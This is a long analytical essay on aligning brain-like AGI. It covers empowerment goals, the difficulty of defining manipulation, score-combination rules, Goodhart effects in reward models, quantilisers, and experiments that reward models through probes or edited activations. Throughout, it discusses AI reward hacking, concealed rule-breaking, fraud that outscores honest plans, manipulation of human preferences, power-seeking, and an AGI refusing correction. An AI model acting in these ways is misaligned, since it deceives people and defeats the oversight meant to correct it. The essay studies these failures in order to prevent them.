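Cannell describes experiments in which Franzmeyer and colleagues trained assistants to increase another agent's options without telling them what that agent wanted. In a grid world, the assistant opened a door for the other agent and, if it planned far enough ahead, moved out of the way of a tunnel with a large reward at the end. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because an agent inside a tunnel has few places to go. In a game of tag, assistants trained this way did better than assistants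 trained with direct supervision. These results show that the idea can work when agents have simple goals and few possible moves.

A longer horizon may not solve the broader problem that the blocked tunnel illustrates. People often give up options on purpose, for instance when they marry or spend their savings on a house. An AGI that valued only the number of options would discourage both unless it foresaw a later gain in power.

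Cannell argues that a selfish AGI and an altruistic one would differ only in whose empowerment they compute. He takes this to mean that altruistic AGI may be easier to build than many people expect. This similarity also makes the worst near miss possible, in which an engineer picks out the wrong agent in the world model, ties the reward to the AGI's own empowerment, and so builds an AGI that seeks power for itself.

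### Advice and manipulation

Every target that defers to people assumes that people's goals are their own. But an AGI could satisfy any instruction by persuading the person to give an easier one. To rule this out, the AGI needs to distinguish manipulation from legitimate advice. In May 2026, Byrnes argued that this distinction may not hold up once we understand well how people work.

He starts from how people ordinarily think about manipulation. If Bob lies about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, most people trace the act back to Bob's will and conclude that Bob manipulated Ahmed. They treat a person's will as the start of a chain of causes. When someone discovers an earlier cause of their own wish, such as a hormone released by an empty stomach, the wish can seem less free. But every wish has earlier causes. An AGI that could predict in detail how each sentence would change someone's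 desires would find no natural point where its influence ended and the person's own will took over.

Whether people call something "manipulation" also depends on whether they approve of it. Byrnes points out that the famous self-help book *How to Win Friends and Influence People* has "influence" in its title, not "manipulate". An AGI with its own goal and a dislike of manipulating people could slowly change what they want and think of it as good advice.

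Byrnes expects the same difficulty with empowerment, corrigibility, helpfulness and obedience, because each is partly about whose will determines what happens. They seem simple to people who share the ordinary picture of free will. He doubts any of them has what Wentworth calls a "True Name", a definition precise enough to hold up when a powerful system optimises for it.

Byrnes goes through several attempts to find a suitable concept. Harms had suggested, as a stopgap, penalising an AI for any change in a person's values relative to what they would have been if it had done nothing. Byrnes objected that true information can also change what people want. Harms replied that he meant only people's ultimate values. The AI could tell someone that a shop is closed, which changes their plan, but it shouldn't tell them harrowing stories about pigs to change how much they care about animals. Byrnes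 conceded that he might have overstated the objection, but he still doesn't know how to give a brain-like AGI a goal that depends on separating ultimate values from plans. The goals he has some idea how to install are simple and concrete, or closely connected with people's feelings.

Another option is an AI that doesn't care what people end up believing or wanting. Byrnes finds this close to the ordinary idea of respecting someone's choices, but he thinks such an AI would explain things badly. A good teacher notices that a student is confused and looks for a better explanation, which means trying to change what the student believes. One commenter suggested the AI could aim for people to understand its evidence fully without caring what they conclude. That seems like an improvement for factual questions, although its choice of which evidence to explain would still influence the conclusion.

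Several commenters thought that Byrnes had given up too much. Deception, for example, can be defined without free will. It occurs when one agent tells another something false or incomplete, the second predictably forms a false belief, and its resulting actions serve the first agent's preferences. This definition covers Bob and the button, but not an AGI that changes what someone wants by telling them only true and relevant things, which is the case that worries Byrnes most. An AGI could therefore have a fairly robust concept of lying and a poor one of manipulation, in which case engineers would do better to attach value to honesty than to corrigibility.

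Byrnes considers the hope that an early AGI could use the confused picture and still be helpful, as people often reliably are. But he compares this with a NASA engineer who sees the moon seem to follow the car at night. The illusion is harmless because the engineer ignores it and calculates trajectories from physics. If an AGI similarly planned with an accurate model of people and kept its idea of manipulation in a separate, less accurate model, that idea might not restrain its plans at all.

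### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth answered that any capable mind must already have solved a version of the problem. He argued that general intelligence probably works by splitting problems into smaller ones and handing each to another run of the same general process. A part working on one subproblem could often do better by taking over the rest of the mind. If the parts routinely did this, the mind couldn't solve anything complicated, so they must have some way of not manipulating one another. He guessed that different minds would arrive at similar solutions, in which case corrigibility would have a True Name after all, though he admitted that the argument doesn't show what that True Name is.

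Byrnes replied with the example of someone who needs to dry a wool sweater in ten minutes to look nice that evening. The hottest dryer setting would dry it in time but shrink it. People don't respond by giving up on looking nice. Byrnes thinks this is because the mind doesn't have separate parts with their own goals. The larger plan stays in the background while attention is on the sweater, as the rest of a painting does while someone looks at one corner. Only the wish to look nice has much valence. Wentworth answered that people do get caught up in subgoals and forget what they were for. Byrnes agreed, but said they usually notice later and learn from it.

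A third participant pointed out that we still need to explain why people manage their own future behaviour in some ways but never think of other ways. For example, a person who wants to remember to buy food might tie a string around a finger, but wouldn't consider making themselves vomit to be hungrier in the shop.

Even if Wentworth is right about minds, the solution may not carry over to people. The parts of a mind receive their subgoals from a larger plan, and that plan determines what counts as interference. People have no such plan, since they are still working out what they want. The reply makes it more plausible that an AGI will have some concept of non-interference, but it gives less reason to think that the AGI could use that concept to decide how to talk to someone who is undecided.

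### Several concepts at once

Engineers can use more than one concept. Besides helpfulness and honesty, Byrnes suggests assessors for whether a plan leaves the AGI's motivation system alone, hurts anyone, has a low impact, or is something an ethical person might plausibly do. He likes the last because it permits familiar kinds of action, whereas a list of prohibitions misses whatever people forgot to include. He also thinks helpfulness alone might cover the rest, including the task itself, since a helpful AGI would work on climate change if its supervisor wanted that.

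If there are several scores, the rule for combining them matters as much as the concepts. Suppose an AGI is trying to make solar panels cheaper and has three plans. Its assessors rate each plan for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and progress on the task:

- Publishing an improved design scores 8, 9, 9 and 6.
- Raising money with test results that leave out the failures scores 5, 5, 5 and 40.
- Raising money with faked results scores 5, 0, 4 and 60.

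| Rule | Publish | Leave out failures | Fake results | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 32 | 55 | 69 | Fake results |
| Add their square roots | 11.3 | 13.0 | 12.0 | Leave out failures |
| Add s / (s + 5) for each score s | 2.45 | 2.39 | 1.87 | Publish |
| Require at least 5 on the first three, then maximise the task | 6 | 40 | Fails | Leave out failures |
| Require at least 6 on the first three, then maximise the task | 6 | Fails | Fails | Publish |

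Fraud scores highest under a plain sum, because 60 points of progress outweigh a complete lack of honesty. Square roots give diminishing returns but still grow without limit, so a large enough task score can make up for anything. Under the third rule, no single score can contribute more than 1. The faked results can't win even with unlimited progress, since their total stays below 1.95. But the misleading results would narrowly beat publishing if their task score rose from 40 to 90.

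Thresholds prevent this kind of trade, but the AGI's choice then depends on where engineers set them. Raising the threshold from 5 to 6 changes the AGI from a misleading fundraiser into an honest one, and a detector's error could easily be larger than 1 point. Using several detectors also provides less protection if the same people labelled the examples for all of them. If three detectors each miss a bad plan 10 percent of the time, all three miss it one time in a thousand when their errors are independent, but could miss it one time in ten if they tend to miss the same plans.

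Harms would object to the whole arrangement, since a task score gives the AGI something to protect from correction. Byrnes thinks some desire for results is necessary, because people who solve hard problems usually care directly about solving them. He worries that this desire would gradually lead the AGI to circumvent its other desires. For example, an AGI required to meet a threshold for following human norms could do so by changing the norms a little at a time. He no longer considers this unavoidable in principle, because an AGI that cares about its own conduct could also foresee the gradual change and object to it. He argues that there should be a workable strength for the desire for results, between too weak to matter and so strong that it overwhelms everything else, but he doesn't know what it is.

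## What happens when a planner searches for the best match to a concept?

An AGI that values human flourishing will prefer whichever plan best matches its concept of flourishing. The more plans it can consider, the more likely it is to choose one nobody had in mind. In his 2016 wiki entry *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky argues that this would happen with most goals people could write down or teach. The highest-scoring outcome tends to lie at an extreme edge of what is possible, where it looks like a very odd example of the goal or not an example at all.

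In one of Yudkowsky's cases, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested that an AI could learn to recognise smiling people and then have the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI would fill all the space it could reach with microscopic smiley faces. If more smiles are better, the AI can fit in the most by making each one as small as possible. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, has pointed out that maximising one thing tends to push everything the goal leaves out to an extreme. For example, an AI that maximised people's safety would reduce their freedom to nothing.

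Patching the goal often just leads to a different extreme plan. Suppose an agent floods a workshop because its programmers asked it to fill a cauldron and gave more points for more water. If they forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, it can build other agents to carry the water. If they award 1 point for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, it may still flood the workshop, because repeatedly refilling the cauldron raises the chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 percent. Early tests may not reveal the problem. A weak AI that wants smiles can get them only by pleasing people, and it can make the microscopic faces only once it is much more capable.

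A learned concept is less literal than a rule about buckets, because the AGI would compare each plan with everything it associates with flourishing. Microscopic faces would match badly. Byrnes still sees a danger, because no future will match the concept perfectly and the closest match may be strange. The AGI might take over the world and stop society from ever changing, since changes would make the match worse. Or it might replace people with an endless game of *The Sims*, in which players run the lives of simulated families. Byrnes doesn't think the game would match the concept well, but it would only have to match better than anything the AGI could arrange with real people, who fall ill and quarrel. He offers both as random examples and thinks the outcome could also be good.

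### How much of the winning score is real?

A simple statistical model shows what a search does to an imperfect score. Let each plan's score S be its true value V plus an error X:

S = V + X

Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. If the planner picks the highest-scoring of n plans, that plan's average score is √2 times the average maximum of n standard normal draws.

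That maximum is 1.54 for ten draws, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. For a million draws it is about 4.86, within 0.01 of the value from a formula that Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) fitted to such maxima in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

The share of a score that is real, on average, depends on the two variances:

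average V for a given S = S × var(V) / (var(V) + var(X))

Here the variances are equal, so half of the winning score is true value and half is error.

| Plans compared | Winning score | Its true value | Its error | True value of the best plan available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.87 | 3.44 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

The planner overestimates the value of its chosen plan, and the overestimate grows from 1.09 to 3.44 as the search widens. But the plan's true value grows just as fast, and the planner always gets about 71 percent of what it would get with a perfect detector. If the error had three times the variance of the true value, only a quarter of the chosen plan's score would be true value, and the best-scoring of a million plans would be worth 2.43, which is worse but still much better than not searching.

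Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this the benign form of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Among plans with the very highest scores, the score is almost useless for telling which plan is better, yet the true value keeps rising. They prove that this also holds for correlated normal variables, as long as true value varies more than error does.

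Without that condition, their formula can give a much worse answer. When V and X have covariance c, the real share becomes

(var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(X) + 2c)

Let var(V) = 1, var(X) = 4 and c = −1.5, so errors tend to be higher for worse plans. The share is then −0.5 / 2 = −0.25, and a plan that scores 6 has an average true value of −1.5, so the planner would do better to choose at random. A detector for flourishing could have errors like these if the plans it overrates tend to be bad ones, like the prosperous-looking village of secret captives.

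### When a few errors are enormous

Normal distributions make huge errors extremely rare, but a real detector may have a few flaws that cause them. Suppose one plan in 100,000 triggers a flaw that adds 50 to its score. A planner that compares ten plans has a 1 in 10,000 chance of encountering such a plan. A planner that compares a million will encounter about ten, and one of them will win. Because the flaw is unrelated to true value, the planner is in effect choosing among only those ten plans. The winner is worth about 1.1 on average, compared with 3.44 without the flaw.

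If the planner went on to compare a billion plans, it would have 10,000 flawed ones to choose from, and the true value of the chosen plan would rise again. This doesn't happen if even rarer plans have even larger errors. A wider search keeps finding larger errors if their distribution is heavy-tailed, which means that the probability of large values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove versions of both results. They model optimisation as choosing at random among all plans whose score exceeds some threshold, and assume that error and true value are independent. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than the true values, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the chosen plans falls back to the average for all plans. If the errors have a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit,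 the average true value of the chosen plans grows without limit.

"Catastrophic" here means that, despite the optimisation, the world ends up no better than if the planner had picked a plan at random. Some readers found the name misleading, because worse outcomes are possible. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which true value is never negative and averages 1, and the largest errors tend to fall on the least valuable plans. With one choice of constants, the average true value of plans scoring above m is about 1/m², so plans that score above 10 are worth about 0.01 on average.

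The weakest assumption in the hopeful theorem is that a plan's error is independent of its true value. A smile on a human-looking face is good evidence of happiness today, but it wouldn't be in a world full of mannequins. Dependent errors can cause trouble even when they are unbiased and light-tailed. Suppose a detector scores very good and very bad plans exactly, but its scores for middling plans, with true values between −1 and 1, have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all the highest scores will then belong to middling plans, and the planner's choice will be worth at most about 1 on average, however hard it searches.

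Kwa and colleagues studied whether real detectors have heavy-tailed errors by examining reward models, which are networks trained to predict how people would rate a language model's answers. They had one, Starling 7B-alpha, score 16,000 answers, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for the strings of text with the highest reward. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and the language model would almost never have written it. It is mildly reassuring that even a deliberate search found no enormous flaw, but an AGI could search far longer, over plans for the real world.

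Limiting the score helps only when the planner weighs it against something else, such as honesty or the risk that the plan will fail. Kwa and colleagues note that a reward with an upper limit prevents their catastrophic result, and a logistic probe's output can't exceed 1. But the probe gets its output by squashing a weighted sum, which leaves the order of the plans unchanged. If a flawed plan has the highest sum, a planner that picks the top-scoring plan will still pick it.

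### Experiments with learned scores

Image classifiers provided an early example. A program can start from any picture and adjust its pixels step by step to increase the classifier's response. The resulting images look like hallucinations, and Google's DeepDream made them famous in 2015. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* compares them with what an AGI might turn the galaxy into if it maximised a reward function learned from data.

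Researchers later measured the same effect in language models. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), they let a fixed reward model play the part of human judgment and called its scores the gold reward. They trained other reward models to imitate it, then optimised a language model against the imitations. The imitation's score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed the curve

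R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the language model's behaviour has moved from where it started. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, the gold reward peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5 and falls back to 0 by d = 12.2.

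Trainers often add a penalty for KL divergence to keep a model close to its original behaviour. In these experiments, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold reward the model reached at a given KL distance from the original. Kwa and colleagues explain why such a penalty could fail completely if errors in the reward were heavy-tailed. Suppose a model gives an answer with a reward of 1,000,000 once in every 100,000 replies. This raises its average reward by 10 while leaving nearly all its behaviour unchanged. If the original model would have given that answer once in a trillion replies, the KL divergence is less than 0.0002.

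Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and fell along the same curve. Models often win unearned approval by writing longer answers, but correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists flattery and made-up reasoning as other ways that models raise their scores.

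The early studies left open how much optimisation a given amount of human feedback can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons in which a judge rated one of two answers as better, and K is the KL divergence that the trainers allow. The researchers sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts and had a 70-billion-parameter model judge up to 300,000 pairs. Then they trained much smaller reward models on those judgments. Their formula explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the gold reward.

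By this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling on the gain by only 41 percent. Picking the best of n answers gives a KL divergence of a little less than log n, so the formula also suggests that a planner gains little by comparing many more plans than the judges have compared, and that doing so risks exploiting the detector's errors.

An AGI's concept of flourishing might support more search than this. Aouad and colleagues assume in their theory that comparisons reveal nothing about answers outside the data, but the AGI would have formed its concept from a vast amount of unlabelled experience. Engineers would use the labels only to find that concept. How much this would help is unknown, because the detector could still respond to the wrong pattern.

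Overoptimisation doesn't always follow the same curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true reward can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover. The paper also points out that a detector that adds the same constant to every score is inaccurate but harmless, because it ranks plans perfectly. It describes an experiment by Wahi (2026) in which a change to a model's prompt raised the score for its explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The model had picked up the expected vocabulary but was no more precise at identifying defects.

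All these measurements come from language models, and most of them used another model in place of people. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to resemble MuZero more than a language model. MuZero is a Google DeepMind system that learned board games and video games by planning with its own model. Such a system searches while it acts, so choosing the best of n answers is probably a closer comparison than a language model's training. In the 2022 experiments, choosing the best of n first raised the gold reward and then began to lower it, both at a smaller KL divergence than with reinforcement learning.

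### Why the AGI wouldn't choose to fool itself

An AGI that replaced everyone with a video game would know that the people were gone, but the game would still score highly on its concept of flourishing. Self-deception is a different failure, in which the AGI changes its own beliefs so that it sees flourishing everywhere.

Byrnes answers that the AGI would judge a plan to change its own beliefs by its current values. If it could either open a clinic or rewire itself to believe that everyone is already healthy, it would compare a future where sick people recover with one where they stay sick and it wrongly believes they are well. The satisfaction it got from that belief would count in the plan's favor only if the AGI already valued that satisfaction for its own sake.

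The commenter who brought up bodybuilders and oil injections had a deeper objection, that people can only value what they can perceive. Someone who values peace among their friends may avoid every argument, even while the friendships get worse. If you tell them this is cowardice, they will judge your advice by their current values, under which avoiding arguments is peace. Similarly, someone who mistakes a paper circle for the moon can protect it easily, but if they accepted the correction, they would have to worry about a distant rock instead. The commenter added that people under stress sometimes retreat to the easier version of a goal even when they know better.

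Byrnes agreed that an AGI could value the wrong thing, or act in ways that defeat its own wishes, even if engineers followed his plan exactly. He distinguishes these failures from choosing to believe something false, which seems right because they need different remedies.

If engineers attached the valence to the appearance of flourishing, the AGI would also refuse to be corrected, because it would judge the correction by its present values. People have some protection against this. A child who loves sweets may eat too many, feel sick, and want fewer afterwards. The commenter described this as the child finding out what it wanted all along, while Byrnes described it as the brainstem changing the child's desires. On either account, experience changes the desire, but Byrnes's plan deliberately switches off or limits such changes after the edit. An AGI that started out loving the appearance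 of flourishing would therefore probably go on loving it.

### Does a value have to act as a score?

In a series of essays in late 2022, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that it is a mistake to picture an agent searching for whatever its values rate most highly. Turner compared two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about how highly an imagined version of the mother would rate each plan. The second child has a reason to look for plans that would fool the imagined mother, but the first does not, because fooling anyone would not get the work done.

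In Turner's view, values influence which plans an agent thinks of and which it carries out. A kind person doesn't search through every possible act for the one that most strongly triggers a feeling of kindness. If they knew that certain strange thoughts could hijack that feeling, they would avoid those thoughts, since acting on them wouldn't help anybody. Such an agent wouldn't need a concept that survives an unlimited search, because it wouldn't want to run one.

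Byrnes's account of thinking, in which the AGI keeps or drops one thought at a time, fits Turner's view fairly well. Shah's point that no real system could compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans also supports Turner's view, because a small search will seldom find the detector's rarest flaws.

But small steps can add up to a large search. At 0.3 seconds a thought, an AGI would have a million thoughts in about three and a half days. It would also build on the thoughts with the highest valence, which should lead it to extreme plans faster than random sampling would. Yudkowsky's entry contains another reply, written years before Turner's essays. One part of an agent's thinking may be maximising something even if the agent as a whole isn't. For instance, the part that suggests solutions might favour whichever one uses the least disk space, and that alone could make the result extreme.

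Turner's argument also applies only to flaws that the agent can recognise as flaws. The child who cares about working hard won't try to fool anyone, but might still copy out pages all evening and feel satisfied if their idea of hard work is slightly wrong. Similarly, an AGI whose concept favours an unchanging society would see the frozen world as one where people flourish, not as a trick played on its values. Turner gives a good reason to expect that an AGI wouldn't go looking for its detector's errors, but the AGI could still run into them while sincerely pursuing its goal.

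### Searching less hard

If extreme optimisation causes the trouble, engineers could instead build a satisficer, an AGI that accepts any plan that is good enough. Yudkowsky objects that flooding the workshop also fills the cauldron, so it counts as good enough and nothing rules it out. The satisficer might even fill the cauldron by building a second agent that maximises. In the threshold model of Kwa and colleagues, a satisficer picks at random among acceptable plans, and with heavy-tailed errors it gains nothing once the threshold is very high.

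Jessica Taylor proposed a more careful version, the quantiliser, in 2016. It starts with a distribution of plans that people consider fairly safe, such as the plans a person might come up with. It ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. If q is 1 percent, no plan can become more than 100 times as likely as it was in the original distribution. The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of picking a plan at random from the original distribution, whatever errors the detector makes.

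The earlier model, with its flaw in one plan out of 100,000, shows what this buys:

| Rule | True value without the flaw | True value with the flaw | Chance of choosing a flawed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Random plan from the top 10 percent | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Random plan from the top 1 percent | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Best of 1,000,000 | 3.44 | About 1.1 | Nearly certain |

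If the detector has no serious flaws, the quantiliser gives up almost half the value a full search would find. If the detector has a serious flaw, the quantiliser does better than the full search and rarely picks a flawed plan. Engineers who don't know which case they are in have a good reason to prefer the quantiliser, especially if a flawed plan could be disastrous rather than just useless.

The protection weakens as the AGI makes more choices. An AGI that makes 1,000 independent choices from the top 1 percent has a 63 percent chance of choosing a flawed plan at least once. Engineers could have it choose one long plan instead of many short ones, but they would need a safe distribution of long plans, and nobody has one for projects people have never attempted. If they used the AGI's own ideas as the starting distribution, the guarantee would depend on how safe those ideas were.

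In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes rejects any method that keeps an AGI's behaviour close to familiar examples. He expects that a safe AGI will have to invent and carry out unfamiliar strategies, because otherwise it couldn't compete with rogue AGIs without such limits, or prevent people from building them. This objection is serious if the AGI's job is to protect the world, but much weaker if the job is to design a better solar panel, because engineers could take a plan from the top 1 percent, check it, and discard it if it looked strange.

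## What have experiments with rewards read from inside a network shown?

Because no brain-like AGI exists yet, researchers have tried parts of the proposal on language models, simulated robots and a small maze-solving network. Some of these experiments reward a system's behavior, while others come closer to rewarding its thoughts, as a concept reward would.

### Rewarding behaviour and rewarding thoughts

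Byrnes calls a reward "behaviorist" if it ignores the AGI's thoughts. He considers such rewards unsafe because they teach an AGI to break rules when nobody will notice. Suppose an AGI gains 1 extra point by breaking a rule and loses 10 if people catch it. If they catch it 5 percent of the time, it gains 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 points on average, so temporal-difference learning gives rule-breaking a positive valence. If the AGI gets better at hiding and people catch it only 1 percent of the time, the average rises to 0.9. A reward that depends on thoughts could subtract 2 points whenever the AGI thinks of itself as breaking a rule. The averages would then be −1.5 and −1.1, so breaking the rule would not be worthwhile even if the AGI hid it well.

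In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes compares this with human compassion. He imagines that an all-powerful being offers him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he presses a button that vaporises a planet of billions of happy aliens. The aliens are too far away to observe, and nobody would ever find out. He would refuse because the thought of their deaths is unpleasant in itself.

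He has never met these aliens, who may have no faces and may communicate by gurgling, so he has to explain why the thought of them triggers compassion. He suggests that innate circuits for faces, voices and touch train a detector that responds to the presence of other people. This detector learns only while people are physically there but still responds to thoughts at other times, so people don't gradually learn that it is fine to cheat an absent friend. Engineers who freeze a thought assessor and keep using its output as reward would be copying this arrangement.

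A frozen detector also keeps its mistakes. If the mere idea of a spider makes someone afraid, thousands of encounters with harmless garden spiders may not cure the fear, because the fear acts as evidence that spiders are frightening.

Engineers may also reward the wrong thought. If they wanted to reward "don't mislead people", they might pick out "don't get caught misleading people" by mistake, which would still encourage concealment. Byrnes expects an AGI to learn the second concept first, because it is more directly connected to people's visible annoyance.

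One commenter doubted that innate compassion influences people as much as Byrnes supposes. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves without objecting, and the commenter thought this changed largely because of culture and explicit reasoning. The objection weakens the human example as evidence that thought-based rewards produce good motives. It doesn't strengthen the case for behaviour-based rewards, which would still favour breaking rules in secret.

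### Paying a language model for a probe's output

The experiment most like a concept reward comes from the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to train Google's Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked claims by searching the web, and the researchers trained the probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

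When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Another probe then estimated the probability p that the retraction or correction had dealt with the error. Gemma itself scored the reply for legibility, l, and for staying on topic, s. The reward was the product:

r = p × l × s

If p is 0.9, l is 0.2 and s is 1, the reward is only 0.18. Because the researchers multiplied the scores instead of adding them, a high score from the probe can't make up for unreadable text.

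The complete system reduced false claims by 58 percent, but only 10 points of that came from the trained model writing without help. Another 13 points came from fixing or retracting claims. The remaining 35 came from inserting these corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate. The 58 percent figure also depends on choosing the best of 32 candidate corrections. The same monitor and inserted corrections reduced an untrained Gemma's false claims by roughly 31 percent. The monitor caught only 56 percent of the trained model's false claims, and the model mishandled 42 percent of those caught.

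The probes still outperformed Gemma's own written ratings by nearly 15 percentage points when the researchers chose among 256 candidate corrections. So Gemma's activations contained information about the corrections that the model could not reliably express in writing, which is encouraging for a plan that relies on knowledge inside a world model. Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search.

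The model made 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so it had not simply become more cautious. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, while its scores on most other benchmarks barely changed. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades, so errors it made in both roles could go undetected. The researchers checked some of its judgments by hand.

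Training a model on a detector's output can make the detector less accurate, so Prasad and colleagues ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. After 360 training steps, the probes chose equally good corrections whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model. The researchers think this could change with more optimisation.

The experiment is also a weaker test of Byrnes's idea because the frozen copy reads the text that the trained model has written. Two models that wrote the same text for different reasons would get the same reward. In Byrnes's terms, this is a behaviour-based reward with a well-informed judge. To reward an AGI for its private plans, engineers would have to read the network that does the planning. They would also need labels for a concept such as flourishing, and nobody can check those labels with a web search.

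### Matching an imagined future to a description

Agents that plan with a learned world model are closer to Byrnes's design. GenRL, which Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2024) describe in *GenRL*, learns its world model from video of simulated bodies and a robot kitchen, without rewards or written descriptions. A separate network that already connects video with language supplies the meaning of a prompt such as "run". GenRL translates the prompt into a sequence of states in the world model, and the agent practises in imagination to match it. The reward is

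r = cos(g(s), g(s*))

Here s is the state the agent imagines, s* is the target state, and g is a simple linear map taken from the world model. The cosine is 1 when g(s) and g(s*) point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

On 14 tasks that appeared in the training data, GenRL scored 0.80 on average, where a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 1. A version that instead translated imagined states into the video-language network's terms scored 0.70, and the best method without a world model scored 0.41. Stating the target in the world model's terms therefore helped, as one would expect from the proposal.

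GenRL did worse than the reversed version on some tasks that end in a still scene, scoring 0.62 against 0.78 on one involving a kitchen burner. The researchers explain that the targets GenRL infers from prompts are often slightly in motion even when the scene should be still. A user can catch this kind of error before the agent trains on the target, because GenRL can turn the target back into pictures. A similar check would be useful for flourishing, although pictures of a happy village would not show whether the target was flourishing itself or just the appearance of it.

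A target can also be too distant to guide a planner. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes LAGO, a system that turns an instruction into several intermediate targets and updates them as the agent moves. The researchers tested it in a grid world where stepping into water ends the attempt. With the goal ten steps away, LAGO succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a network that imitated demonstrations. LAGO failed with only one target, and adding more helped up to about five.

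On the longest routes, LAGO did worse than a version given intermediate targets from the true shortest path, and even that version succeeded only 39 percent of the time at 18 steps. In Byrnes's plan, stored valences on useful habits would serve as the intermediate targets. LAGO learned its targets from 10,000 expert demonstrations with written labels, but nobody has demonstrations of how to bring about large-scale human flourishing.

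Barbeau and colleagues also tried scoring actions directly with vision-language networks, which they gave perfect forecasts of each action's outcome. Scoring with one general-purpose network succeeded in only 6 percent of trials in the grid world and none in a robot task. With a network trained on robot data, the success rates were 8.8 and 12.5 percent, respectively. Training that network further on each environment helped a lot, but it remained 44 points behind LAGO in the grid world.

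A more capable scoring network can do much better. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor trained to forecast video in the internal format of a large video-language network. The planner predicts the result of each candidate movement and picks the movement whose result best matches the instruction. Choosing among 12 movements, it succeeded on 87 percent of 288 simulated tasks with new pictures and instructions. Ten robot policies that learned from the same demonstrations averaged 22 percent.

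With real future video in place of forecasts, the planner succeeded 93 percent of the time, 6 points more than with forecasts. Scoring with a smaller version of the same video-language network reduced that 93 percent to 33, and scoring with an older type of network reduced it to 0. A poor scoring network therefore lowered the success rate far more than imperfect forecasts did.

The planner also completed 55 of 60 picking and placing tasks on a real robot arm. In two of the five failures, it chose an object close to the right one. The planner compared only 16 candidates per decision in these tasks, so the results provide little evidence about the extreme plans that a wide search might find. In one simulated test, it searched more widely for where to slide the robot's fingertip to push a named cube. About half of 300 chosen pushes moved the cube at least 3 centimetres, and none moved a different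 cube. That is mildly reassuring, but the search covered only two coordinates on a tabletop.

GenRL trains its agent on the match, as a concept reward would. The other two systems use the match only to choose actions, which is more like retargeting a search. All three score an imagined future, so in one sense they evaluate thoughts, but these futures contain little beyond what a camera could record. A robot that imagined handing someone a cup would get the same score whether it wanted to help them or to win their trust.

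### Redirecting an agent by changing its activations

In an early experiment on changing a trained agent's goal, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Mini and colleagues looked for the parts of the network responsible for each goal.

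The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations, and the researchers found that 11 of them tracked the position of the cheese. To test this, they replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones from another maze. They then checked the network's preferred move at the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner separated. The move changed in 40 percent of mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place.

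The researchers then raised a single activation, out of 32,768 at that stage, to 5.5. The network often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Some places were much harder to send it to, especially those far from its usual route to the corner. Changing all 11 channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still. The network must therefore have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found. Engineers retargeting an AGI could face the same problem and leave part of its old goal in place.

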